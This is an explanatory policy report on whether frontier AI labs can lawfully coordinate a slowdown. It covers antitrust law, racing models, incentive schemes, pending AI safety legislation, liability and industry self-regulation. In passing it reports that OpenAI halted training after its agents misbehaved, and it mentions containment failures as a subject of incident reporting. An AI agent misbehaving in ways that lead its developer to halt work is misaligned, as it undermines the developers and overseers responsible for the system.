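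The two models differ mainly over whether one state's restraint lowers the risk. In the model by Roussel and colleagues it does, because a careful state may win. Greater fear of catastrophe therefore makes a pause easier to sustain. In Tan's model, states gain no protection by waiting, so even a serious accident wouldn't slow them down. An outsider that thinks its rivals will go ahead regardless is in the same position as the states in Tan's model. Inspections could change that belief. But Tan finds that they slow a race during development and make it unstable near the end, when one side may try to break away. For that stage, Tan proposes sharing the prize so that the side that comes second has less to fear.

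## Does competition law allow labs and data producers to coordinate?

Even if labs could verify a joint pause, agreeing to one might be illegal. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) is meant to stop rivals from cooperating at their customers' expense, and an agreement among the leading labs to release better models more slowly looks a lot like that. The same law applies when publishers agree on a minimum price for selling their work to a lab.

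### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Agreements to fix prices, divide up a market or restrict output are usually illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without examining their effects or justification. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

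Suppose two bakeries agree to bake no more than 100 loaves a day each. That is an output restriction, even if both were losing money. If they instead share the cost of an oven, a court would ask whether customers gain more from cheaper baking than they lose from weaker competition.

A joint pause resembles an agreement among competitors to limit output, because labs would agree to stop developing or releasing products. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court that saw it this way would find it illegal per se, regardless of the danger the labs wanted to avert.

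The US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce the Act in civil cases, but their approval wouldn't protect a pause from other lawsuits. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. As a hypothetical example, if a six-month pause made each of 40 million subscriptions worth $1 a month less, the losses would be $240 million and the damages $720 million.

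### Why a safety defence may fail

In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court considered a limit on how many football games colleges could televise. It said that output limits are ordinarily illegal per se, but applied the rule of reason because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things, such as the rules of the game. Under the rule of reason, it still struck down the limit.

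Labs could try to use the same exception. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), courts may also avoid the per se rule for types of arrangements they have little experience with, such as safety pauses. Labs would find it harder to argue that AI models can't exist without a joint pause, since they already sell them without one.

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is a bigger obstacle. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their ban by arguing that competition was dangerous. Labs that say competition makes them cut corners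 on safety are making much the same argument.

Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on people who aren't party to any transaction. But unsafe bridges also harm third parties, so AI differs mostly in scale. Labs would have a better defence for a common testing standard, because they could argue that it benefits competition by making their products more trustworthy and so helping them win customers. This is much harder to argue for a pause, which keeps better products off the market.

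### From solo pauses to formal agreements

The table ranks forms of cooperation by legal exposure, drawing on Felstead's analysis.

| Form of cooperation | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| One lab pauses alone | Very low | There is no agreement |
| Labs share safety research and tests | Low | Each remains free to sell what it likes |
| Labs share incident reports | Low to moderate | Reports may reveal commercial plans |
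| A common auditor can order pauses | High | One lab's failed test stops another lab's work |
| Labs sign a pause agreement | Very high | They promise one another to restrict output |

A lab that pauses after seeing a rival pause is still acting alone. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar behaviour by competitors doesn't by itself show an agreement. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could therefore, in principle, legally pace their development if each watched the other and responded. Real labs would find it hard to start at the same time or learn about each other's unreleased models without talking, and their talks could become evidence of an agreement.

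OpenAI has pledged to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it instead, if such a project comes close to its goal first. It could stop competing on its own, but it would probably need the other company's consent to help. Felstead argues that carrying out the pledge might therefore create an illegal agreement.

Shared safety testing carries less risk under competition law than some other forms of coordination. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Testing unreleased models could catch dangers earlier, but it might also reveal when a rival plans to release a model and what the model can do. Incident reports carry a similar risk if they include such details. A lab can reduce that risk by describing what went wrong and leaving out release dates, prices and customers.

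When labs use a common auditor, each lab signs a separate contract with the auditor and promises its rivals nothing. But if the contracts require lab B to pause when lab A fails a test, they work much like an agreement between A and B. Felstead thinks that if the auditor were independent and applied fixed tests that left no room for discretion, the labs could make a reasonable case for the rule of reason.

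### Effective pauses are easier to prosecute

Felstead argues that the features that make a pause work also help to prove that an agreement exists. Labs that don't trust one another need firm commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating, and a plaintiff could use each of these to show what the labs had agreed. A vague, voluntary pause is legally safer because it binds nobody, but that also means no lab can rely on the others to pause.

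Legal risk can undermine cooperation even in the assurance version of the two-lab example, where a lab adopts the standard if it is more than 50 percent sure that its rival will too. If a joint agreement exposes each lab to an expected legal cost of 0.5, the payoff from joint adoption falls from 3 to 2.5, and a lab must be more than 67 percent sure. If the legal cost is above 1, a lab does better by defecting even when it is certain that its rival will comply.

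Even if a lab would probably win in court, its lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation and follow-on class actions.

### The dispute over an exemption

In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. By June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject, and several respondents asked them to protect safety cooperation among AI labs.

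The dispute became much more heated in September, when Amodei's essay calling for slower progress asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's Altman replied that labs didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that some senators had already tried to get an exemption through Congress. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

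The "moat-digging" charge in that headline is that established companies want to keep new competitors out. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, had expressed a similar suspicion on September 15, as Godoy (2026) reports in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He objected that companies were asking for both new regulations, which would make it harder for newcomers to enter, and an exemption, which would let the incumbents stop competing with one another. He was giving a personal opinion, not announcing FTC policy. Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

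The strongest argument for narrow protection from competition law is that legal uncertainty deters even lawful cooperation. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) suggests that fear of regulators may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models. Felstead opposes a general exemption, but would protect coordinated pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review.

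Others think existing law leaves labs enough room to coordinate. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs can already do more together than the argument over a waiver suggests. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, the most common view was that labs need no exemption but would benefit from official guidance. The labs have run joint tests, exchanged information through the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, which gives this view some support. But none of those arrangements limits how fast labs develop AI, so they provide little evidence about whether a pause would be legal.

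Opponents of an exemption see it as cover for ordinary collusion. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for one "a ruse". Some past cases support this suspicion. In the 1980s, US makers of steel electrical conduit packed a standards meeting with people who would vote to keep plastic conduit out of a fire safety code. They claimed plastic was dangerous, but it also threatened their sales. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because German carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. An agreement on a safety standard can therefore hold back a company that would have done better.

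The two sides are partly arguing about different requests. A waiver for discussing tests and accidents would mostly cover conduct that is likely already legal, so little competition would be lost. An exemption for a slowdown would permit something close to what the Sherman Act most clearly forbids. Even then, the "moat" charge doesn't fit a pause among incumbents very well, because a pause would give outsiders time to catch up. The charge is more convincing if the incumbents also win regulations that newcomers can't afford to meet, which was Ferguson's concern.

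### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (which makes Grok) and Google in a federal court in Northern California. They want to represent all paying US subscribers to those services. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable.

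The plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to September 12, when Amodei published the essay and Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with it. They cite *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement by AI companies' employees, as an earlier sign of coordination. They don't object to a lab slowing down on its own or to labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-seeking companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs therefore want competition or the government to set the pace, rather than agreements between labs.

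To win, a challenger must first prove that there was an agreement. An essay and three approving replies are more than parallel behaviour, but they set no speed, starting date or penalty. That lack of detail makes them weak evidence of a conspiracy, though it would also have made the pause a poor one. The July statement may be even weaker evidence, because it asked the government to act, and US law generally protects competitors who lobby together. The labs' later actions also look more like separate decisions. OpenAI halted training on September 25 after its agents misbehaved, and Anthropic announced its six-week delay two months later.

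The subscribers would also have to show how much they lost, which means estimating how good the models would have become without the alleged agreement. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026. Even if the suit fails, it shows that customers may sue labs over a slowdown before anyone has signed an agreement.

### Ways to reduce the legal risk

| Remedy | What labs would get | Would it cover a pause? | Would it protect against private suits? |
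|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidelines | An account of how the agencies judge cooperation | It could promise the rule of reason | No |
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's view of one specific plan | Only the plan described | No |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason and lower damages | Probably not | Partly |
| New exemption | Legal permission for named conduct | If Congress included it | Yes, for that conduct |
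| Law requiring a pause | A legal duty in place of an agreement | Yes | Largely |

Guidelines are the easiest to introduce and to revise. The old ones included "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to hurt competition, such as joint research where at least three other independent projects could compete with it. That research zone wouldn't help the frontier labs much, because an agreement among nearly all of them would leave too few independent competitors. New guidelines could describe legally safe ways to share tests and information about incidents. FTC chair Ferguson is suspicious of an exemption, but he voted against withdrawing the old guidelines, so he may not be suspicious of guidance.

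A business review letter gives the Justice Department's response to a particular proposal, in which labs would describe, for example, an auditor's powers and the information it could pass on. This gives labs more certainty than general guidelines, but they would have to ask again if the plan changed much. Neither the letter nor the guidelines bind private plaintiffs, and a new administration could take a different view.

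The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects many joint research projects. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the agencies can limit damages to the actual loss rather than triple it. In the two-lab example, an expected cost of 1.2 from treble damages would make joint adoption impossible to sustain. Limiting damages to the actual loss would cut that cost to 0.4 and restore the assurance game, with a trust threshold of about 63 percent. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it probably covers shared tests but not a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to cover pauses with narrow safety triggers.

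Congress could also copy a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for information and assistance related to the risks of frontier models. The draft would suit incident reports well, but it isn't clear that a promise to stop training would count as "assistance".

One expert in the Chamber's survey feared that a statute could quickly become outdated and that short-term politics might shape it. Those risks are a good reason to use guidance instead for tests and incident reports, where labs probably need reassurance more than new rights. But guidance wouldn't protect labs from private lawsuits over a binding pause. A law that required labs to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because they would be stopping to obey the law and not because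 they had conspired to.

### When publishers bargain together

Data producers face the same rules. If ten publishers agree that none will license its articles for less than $5 million, they are fixing a price. If they agree to block a lab's crawlers until it pays, they are also organising a boycott.

Sympathetic motives give little protection under US antitrust law. In 1983 lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, stopped taking new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court ruled in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) that this was illegal per se, even though the fees were low and better pay might have improved their clients' defence. US law lets employees bargain collectively over pay, but many writers and illustrators are freelancers, whom it usually doesn't cover.

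Collective licensing can avoid the per se ban on joint price-setting. In *Broadcast Music, Inc. v. CBS* (1979), songwriters' organisations jointly set the fee for blanket licences, which let a broadcaster play millions of songs for one payment. The Supreme Court declined to treat this as per se illegal. A broadcaster could hardly negotiate with every songwriter, so the blanket licence was in some ways a new product. Songwriters also remained free to sell their rights separately.

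Publishers face a dilemma much like the one Felstead describes for labs. The Internet Licensing Collective lets its members make their own deals, which makes the scheme easier to defend in court than an exclusive arrangement but gives publishers less bargaining power.

The case for a joint licence is stronger when a lab needs all the works. In the ten-publisher example, if only eight publishers were willing to sell, their separate prices might add up to more than the lab would pay, so one joint price could help both sides. If all ten are willing to sell, they are substitutes, and a joint price mainly stops them from undercutting each other, which is much more likely to raise antitrust concerns.

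Publishers can also act without an agreement, for example by separately accepting Cloudflare's default block on training crawlers. A class action is another option, because its members pursue legal claims under a judge's supervision instead of jointly setting a price for future sales.

### Bargaining codes and European law

Governments can explicitly permit joint bargaining. A US bill, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, would have let news publishers negotiate as a group with the largest online platforms for a limited time. A Senate committee approved a version in 2022, but Congress didn't pass it.

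Australia's 2021 bargaining code lets news businesses negotiate as a group with any platform the government designates. If talks fail, each side submits a final offer to an arbitrator, who must normally choose one of the two. This gives both sides a reason to make moderate offers. For example, if the arbitrator thinks a fair price is 30 and the publishers ask for 50, a platform that offered 5 would lose, because 50 is closer to 30, while one that offered 15 would win.

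Google and Meta signed deals with Australian publishers without being designated, but Meta said in 2024 that it wouldn't renew its deals. When Canada passed a similar law, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there. A right to bargain gives sellers little leverage if the buyer can manage without their product. The same would apply to a lab that already had enough training data, though less so to one that needed current news.

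EU law also bans price fixing and boycotts among competitors, but it has no strict equivalent of the per se rule. Under Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, companies can defend a restrictive agreement if they prove that it brings economic or technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, imposes only necessary restrictions and leaves real competition in place. A common safety test might meet those conditions, but a pause would be harder to justify. An American exemption wouldn't protect labs in Europe, so those that sell there would need to comply with both US and EU law.

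European creators have somewhat more room to act together. European Commission guidelines from 2022 allow some self-employed people who work alone to bargain collectively over their working conditions, especially when the other side is much stronger. This could help a freelance illustrator but not a newspaper company. EU law also lets member states adopt extended collective licensing, in which an organisation that represents many rights holders can license similar works by non-members unless they opt out. The buyer gets a licence that covers nearly all works of that kind, and non-members who do nothing can still be paid.

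Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 can help publishers without a joint boycott. It lets the competition regulator impose rules on firms it designates as especially powerful in a digital market. If such a firm breaks a requirement to offer fair payment terms, the regulator can eventually choose between the two sides' final offers. The regulator designated Google's search business in October 2025, so a publisher could get help bargaining with Google over search, but not with a lab the regulator hasn't designated.

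## How could governments, insurers and industry bodies change the incentives?

A law can require all labs to do something that might be illegal for them to agree on privately. Governments, insurers and industry bodies can also change what a lab gains from being careful or careless. In the two-lab example, a fine lowers the payoff of 4 that a lab gets by skipping tests while its rival runs them. A subsidy raises the payoff for adopting the standard, and a promise to share profits reduces what a lab loses by coming second.

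### Punishing and rewarding rivals

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues added punishments and rewards to their earlier model of firms that copy successful rivals. In the typical short race described earlier, unsafe firms move 1.5 steps per round and safe firms move one, and safe development spreads only if the risk of disaster is above 78 percent. In the new version, some safe firms slow down a rival that has just been unsafe, for instance by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share research. Doing so also slows the punishing firm.

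If punishment slows both firms by 0.75 steps per round, the unsafe firm still wins but takes about twice as long, which roughly halves the value of the prize per round. The researchers' formula implies that punishers then outperform unsafe firms in an evenly mixed population if the risk is above 67 percent. If punishment stops both firms, the threshold falls to 33 percent. Punishers then have the advantage throughout the dilemma zone, where firms would be better off developing safely but unsafe development spreads.

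However, punishers have a collective action problem of their own. Once the unsafe firms are gone, a safe firm that never punishes anyone does just as well as a punisher, so punishers can gradually disappear and unsafe firms can then return.

Punishment can also leave firms worse off by spreading safe development when the risk is low. At a 20 percent risk, two unsafe firms get 60 each per round and two safe firms get 50. If punishing slows the punisher by only 0.1 steps per round but slows its target by a full step, the punisher wins the race and gets about 90, while the unsafe firm gets almost nothing. In an evenly mixed population, punishers therefore average 70 and unsafe firms 30. Safe development spreads, and every firm ends up with 50 instead of 60. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although their model leaves out bystanders, who might prefer the safer result.

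Rewards don't cause this problem in the model. A rewarding firm gives up some of its own speed to help a safe rival go faster, perhaps by lending it staff or sharing knowledge. In one example, a reward slows the giver by 1.5 steps per round and speeds up the recipient by 3. Rewarding firms then outperform unsafe ones if the risk is above 44 percent. But a safe firm that accepts rewards without giving any does better still, so rewarding firms stay rare. In the dilemma zone, punishment usually works at least as well, unless rewards are large and speed up the recipient much more than they slow the giver.

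The researchers therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high. Rival labs would struggle to organise either, since a joint refusal to work with an unsafe lab could count as an illegal boycott. A government can fine an unsafe lab without slowing the careful ones. In the model, this makes government punishments very efficient, so they are more useful in a dangerous race but also more likely to go too far in a fairly safe one.

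### Sharing the prize

In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, teams cut back on safety because they mind losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends that model to teams that have promised to give part of any extreme profits to good causes. The promise reduces the value of winning. It also makes losing less painful, because some of the winner's profits go to causes that the loser also values.

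In the earlier example, teams A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and an enmity of 0.5. Without a windfall clause, A's safety level is 0.6. Now assume both teams consider a dollar given to good causes three quarters as valuable as a dollar they win themselves. If both have pledged 47 percent of the windfall, A can take every precaution and still win. A's payoff rises from 0.6 to 0.88, and B's from 0.3 to 0.62. A smaller pledge would leave some risk of disaster, and a larger one would give away more of the prize without making the race safer.

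Signing is most attractive in the most dangerous races, because teams have the most to gain from safety. But a leader far enough ahead to take every precaution anyway has no reason to sign. In the example, A would also refuse if it valued donations at less than 37.5 percent of its own winnings. To guarantee total safety, teams that sign before they know who is ahead must pledge the whole windfall.

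The paper suggests that the clause should take effect only if every competitor signs, so that signatories aren't left at a disadvantage, but one refusal would then block the whole scheme. Enforcement is another difficulty, since a company with enormous profits might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. The model also assumes that the prize is easy to divide, which is true of money but less so of prestige or a military advantage.

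A tax on extreme profits could similarly shrink the gap between winning and losing the race, without requiring every lab to sign an agreement. It would make the race safer only if the losing lab valued what the government did with the money, and a foreign rival might not pay it.

### The price of computing power

A government could also tax the chips that labs use, or subsidise them for careful labs. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) examined both options in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*. In their model, developers divide their spending between performance and safety, and more capable systems need more safety work to keep the risk the same.

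Making computing power more expensive reduces spending on both safety and performance. In races between identical developers, this makes disaster less likely only if performance grows faster than safety as spending increases. As a hypothetical example, a higher price might lead labs to buy half as much computing power. If this reduces their safety work by 20 percent, but their weaker models need 30 percent less of it, the models become safer. If the two figures are swapped, the models become more dangerous.

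A large enough subsidy to one developer can make the risk as low as the government likes, by giving that developer a big enough lead that it can be careful without being overtaken. A small subsidy usually reduces the risk if it goes to a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals, but often increases the risk if the developer is only slightly more so. In the racing models, subsidizing a careful lab that is behind can also increase the risk, because it can bring the lab level with the leader and lead both to take fewer precautions.

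These results are difficult to use in practice. A government would have to know whether safety or performance responds more to extra computing power, and which labs are careful and which only appear to be. It would also be choosing a winner, which the other labs would fight. A domestic tax on chips could also push development abroad.

### Rules that bind every lab

In the two-lab example, a legal duty to run the tests, backed by a penalty, would make skipping them less profitable and give each lab more reason to think the other will run them. Amodei makes a similar argument for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes the warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

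The table compares the main laws and proposals on catastrophic risk.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main duties | Who can stop a dangerous model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | Nobody under this law |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | Nobody under this law |
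| EU AI Act | In force | Test the most capable models, reduce severe risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | The European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | Publish a framework and pass a yearly audit; the largest labs also need a licensed outside verifier | The US Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Leaked in October | Accept regular outside evaluations and meet security requirements | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
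| Amodei's five principles | Outline | Assess risks, pass mandatory tests, admit evaluators and limit speed | The government |

The two state laws mainly turn the labs' voluntary frameworks into legal duties. A lab can still choose its own limits, but it risks a fine if it ignores the ones it has published. European rules go further by imposing duties on developers of the most capable models that those developers didn't write themselves. The duty to report incidents also covers some containment failures. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, a "serious cybersecurity breach" can involve either the model or its physical infrastructure.

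The penalties differ enormously. Suppose a lab with $20 billion in annual revenue commits one violation that lasts 90 days.

| Rule | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million |
| RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat offence |
| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties | $90 million |
| EU AI Act | $600 million |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency order | $900 million |

If the lab could make $200 million by skipping a required test, only the last two fines would be large enough to deter it, and only if it expected to get caught. With a one in three chance of getting caught, the expected European fine would only just match the gain. Labs may also obey for other reasons, such as their reputation or fear of a lawsuit.

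### The rival bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its duties would increase with a developer's size. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office explains that only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, including inside the lab, for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a full one.

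The bill also tries to keep verifiers honest. If labs can choose their own auditors, auditors have a reason to attract business by being lenient, so competition among labs can lower auditing standards. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, would require verifiers to prove their independence from the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the lab had failed to fix it.

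Anthropic's draft bill gives auditors more freedom. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them.

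Blocking a model would also be harder under Anthropic's draft. The danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and threaten more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court, which would weigh the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public. A court order could last 45 days, according to Rijo (2026) in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*.

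The draft does have some advantages over the FRONTIER Act. Hashim praises its provisions on security, containment failures and automated AI research. It also has a lower computing threshold, 10²⁵ operations, with a revenue test of $500 million, so it could cover models that the FRONTIER Act would miss. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill after safety advocates criticised it. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs as saying that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted Congress to pass, and that ideas about pacing, for example, were too new to turn into legislation.

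Amodei's November principles are much stricter. Under them, the government could block internal training and deployment as well as public releases, and the law would limit both how quickly new models help to build their successors and how fast the industry advances. Amodei also wants to let states go further than federal law in most areas, while the leaked draft and the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adding their own duties on many of the same subjects. The Act's sponsors want to avoid what one of them called a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

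Only Amodei's outline directly addresses the race for speed. An audit makes a lab more careful at its current pace, but two labs that pass can still race each other. In Gan's model, a common rule on speed reduces the chance of catastrophe far more than extra safety work does. However, a speed limit is the hardest of these rules to measure and enforce.

None of the federal proposals is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since July 23, when the House received it and sent it to two committees. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. But one policy expert told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any regulation they passed.

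### Liability and insurance

Liability makes a lab pay for harm after it happens. It applies to every lab without the need for a new regulator, and a lab that expects to pay has a reason to prevent accidents that no rule covers. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that labs should be responsible for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every AI law.

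Liability works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose a lab worth $500 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves the public an average of $25 billion but saves the lab at most $2.5 billion. If it costs $5 billion, the lab will skip it. Liability also fails if the disaster destroys the courts that would enforce it.

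Governments could require every lab to buy insurance, and shut down any lab that couldn't get it. The lab would then pay for part of the risk in advance, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the lab. But the losses could still be larger than the policy covers, and the premium wouldn't reflect the excess. If the policy in the example covered $10 billion, the precaution would cut the fair premium by only about $50 million. An insurer could do more by refusing to cover a lab that didn't take the precaution.

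Insurers also need to estimate the risk. They can learn from thousands of ordinary chatbot errors, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from some policies. Insurance may therefore be hardest to get for catastrophic risks, where the public most needs it.

US nuclear law partly solves this problem by making operators insure one another. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident anywhere in the country costs more than that, every operator must contribute up to about $160 million for each of its reactors. One operator's carelessness can therefore cost all the others money. A similar rule for AI would give labs a financial reason to worry about a rival's containment, although an insurance pool among a handful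 of labs would be far too small to pay for a global catastrophe.

### Self-regulation with and without sanctions

The US chemical industry launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required members to follow codes on pollution and safety, partly to restore public trust. At first the association didn't check compliance independently and had no explicit penalties for members that broke the codes.

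*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with non-members across about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996, and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that joining raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

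One explanation is free-riding, since companies could benefit from the programme's good name without paying to meet its standards. It is hard to know how the same companies would have behaved outside the programme, but neither study is evidence that a shared promise is enough. The association later required outside certification.

The nuclear industry created a much stronger system. Nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include experts from other operators, inspect each plant and give it a confidential rating from 1 to 5. INPO shows the ratings to the operators' chief executives as a group, so a poor rating is embarrassing. The industry's mutual insurer also requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when setting premiums.

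Peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania in the 1980s, but its owner did little. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the board for change, and the company's top executives left. Peer pressure became much more effective once the regulator had shown that it would act.

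In July 2026 Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for AI. These precedents suggest that its effect will depend less on how good its standards are than on what happens to a lab that fails to meet them. A body that only published advice could end up like the early Responsible Care programme, and labs might use their membership to argue that they didn't need regulation. INPO's example suggests giving the body access to unreleased models and making its ratings affect insurance. A regulator would also need the power to stop a lab that ignored the body. The White House accord provides none of those sanctions.

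AI labs might cooperate less readily than nuclear operators. When operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), most were local monopolies that didn't compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing their mistakes and safety methods. A lab that lets a rival's experts inspect its models could lose its lead. A similar body for AI would therefore probably need independent inspectors rather than staff from competing labs, and strict rules on what those inspectors could tell member labs.

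### Would regulation protect the leading labs?

Compliance costs can protect large companies from new competitors. Rules that cost $20 million a year to follow would take 0.1 percent of revenue from a lab earning $20 billion, but 40 percent from one earning $50 million. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious of Amodei's proposals for a related reason, that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow down. The proposals could still be good for the public, and a speed limit would constrain the leader most, but they need scrutiny from people with no stake in the company.

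Exempting smaller developers reduces this problem but could also exempt dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act's audits would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, so a start-up that found a much cheaper way to build a dangerous model could avoid them. Rules could instead depend on what a model can do, but a small company would then have to pay for tests before it knew whether the rules applied.

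Rules can also become outdated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic favoured only transparency laws in 2023 and 2024 because detailed rules might have created pointless work while missing the most important risks. By June 2026, he wanted mandatory tests and a power to block models, based on how the US government regulates aircraft. The paper also called for fines tied to global revenue that rise with repeated violations.

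Letting a regulator update the details would help rules keep pace with the technology. The FRONTIER Act would let officials set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and license verifiers whose methods stay current. By contrast, under Anthropic's draft, stronger federal standards would require another act of Congress. But officials could use broad powers to favour some companies or punish others. Amodei therefore wants a clear administrative process for decisions to block a model, and the FRONTIER Act would let developers challenge emergency orders in court.

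Strict rules might also push development to other countries. Laws that apply to everyone who sells in a market limit this effect, since a lab that moves its headquarters must still follow EU rules if it keeps its European customers. These laws are less effective against foreign developers that don't sell in the market or that publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Amodei would combine domestic rules with stricter controls on China's access to chips and data centres. Such controls could preserve America's lead while its labs slowed down, but they would not make Chinese developers more careful.
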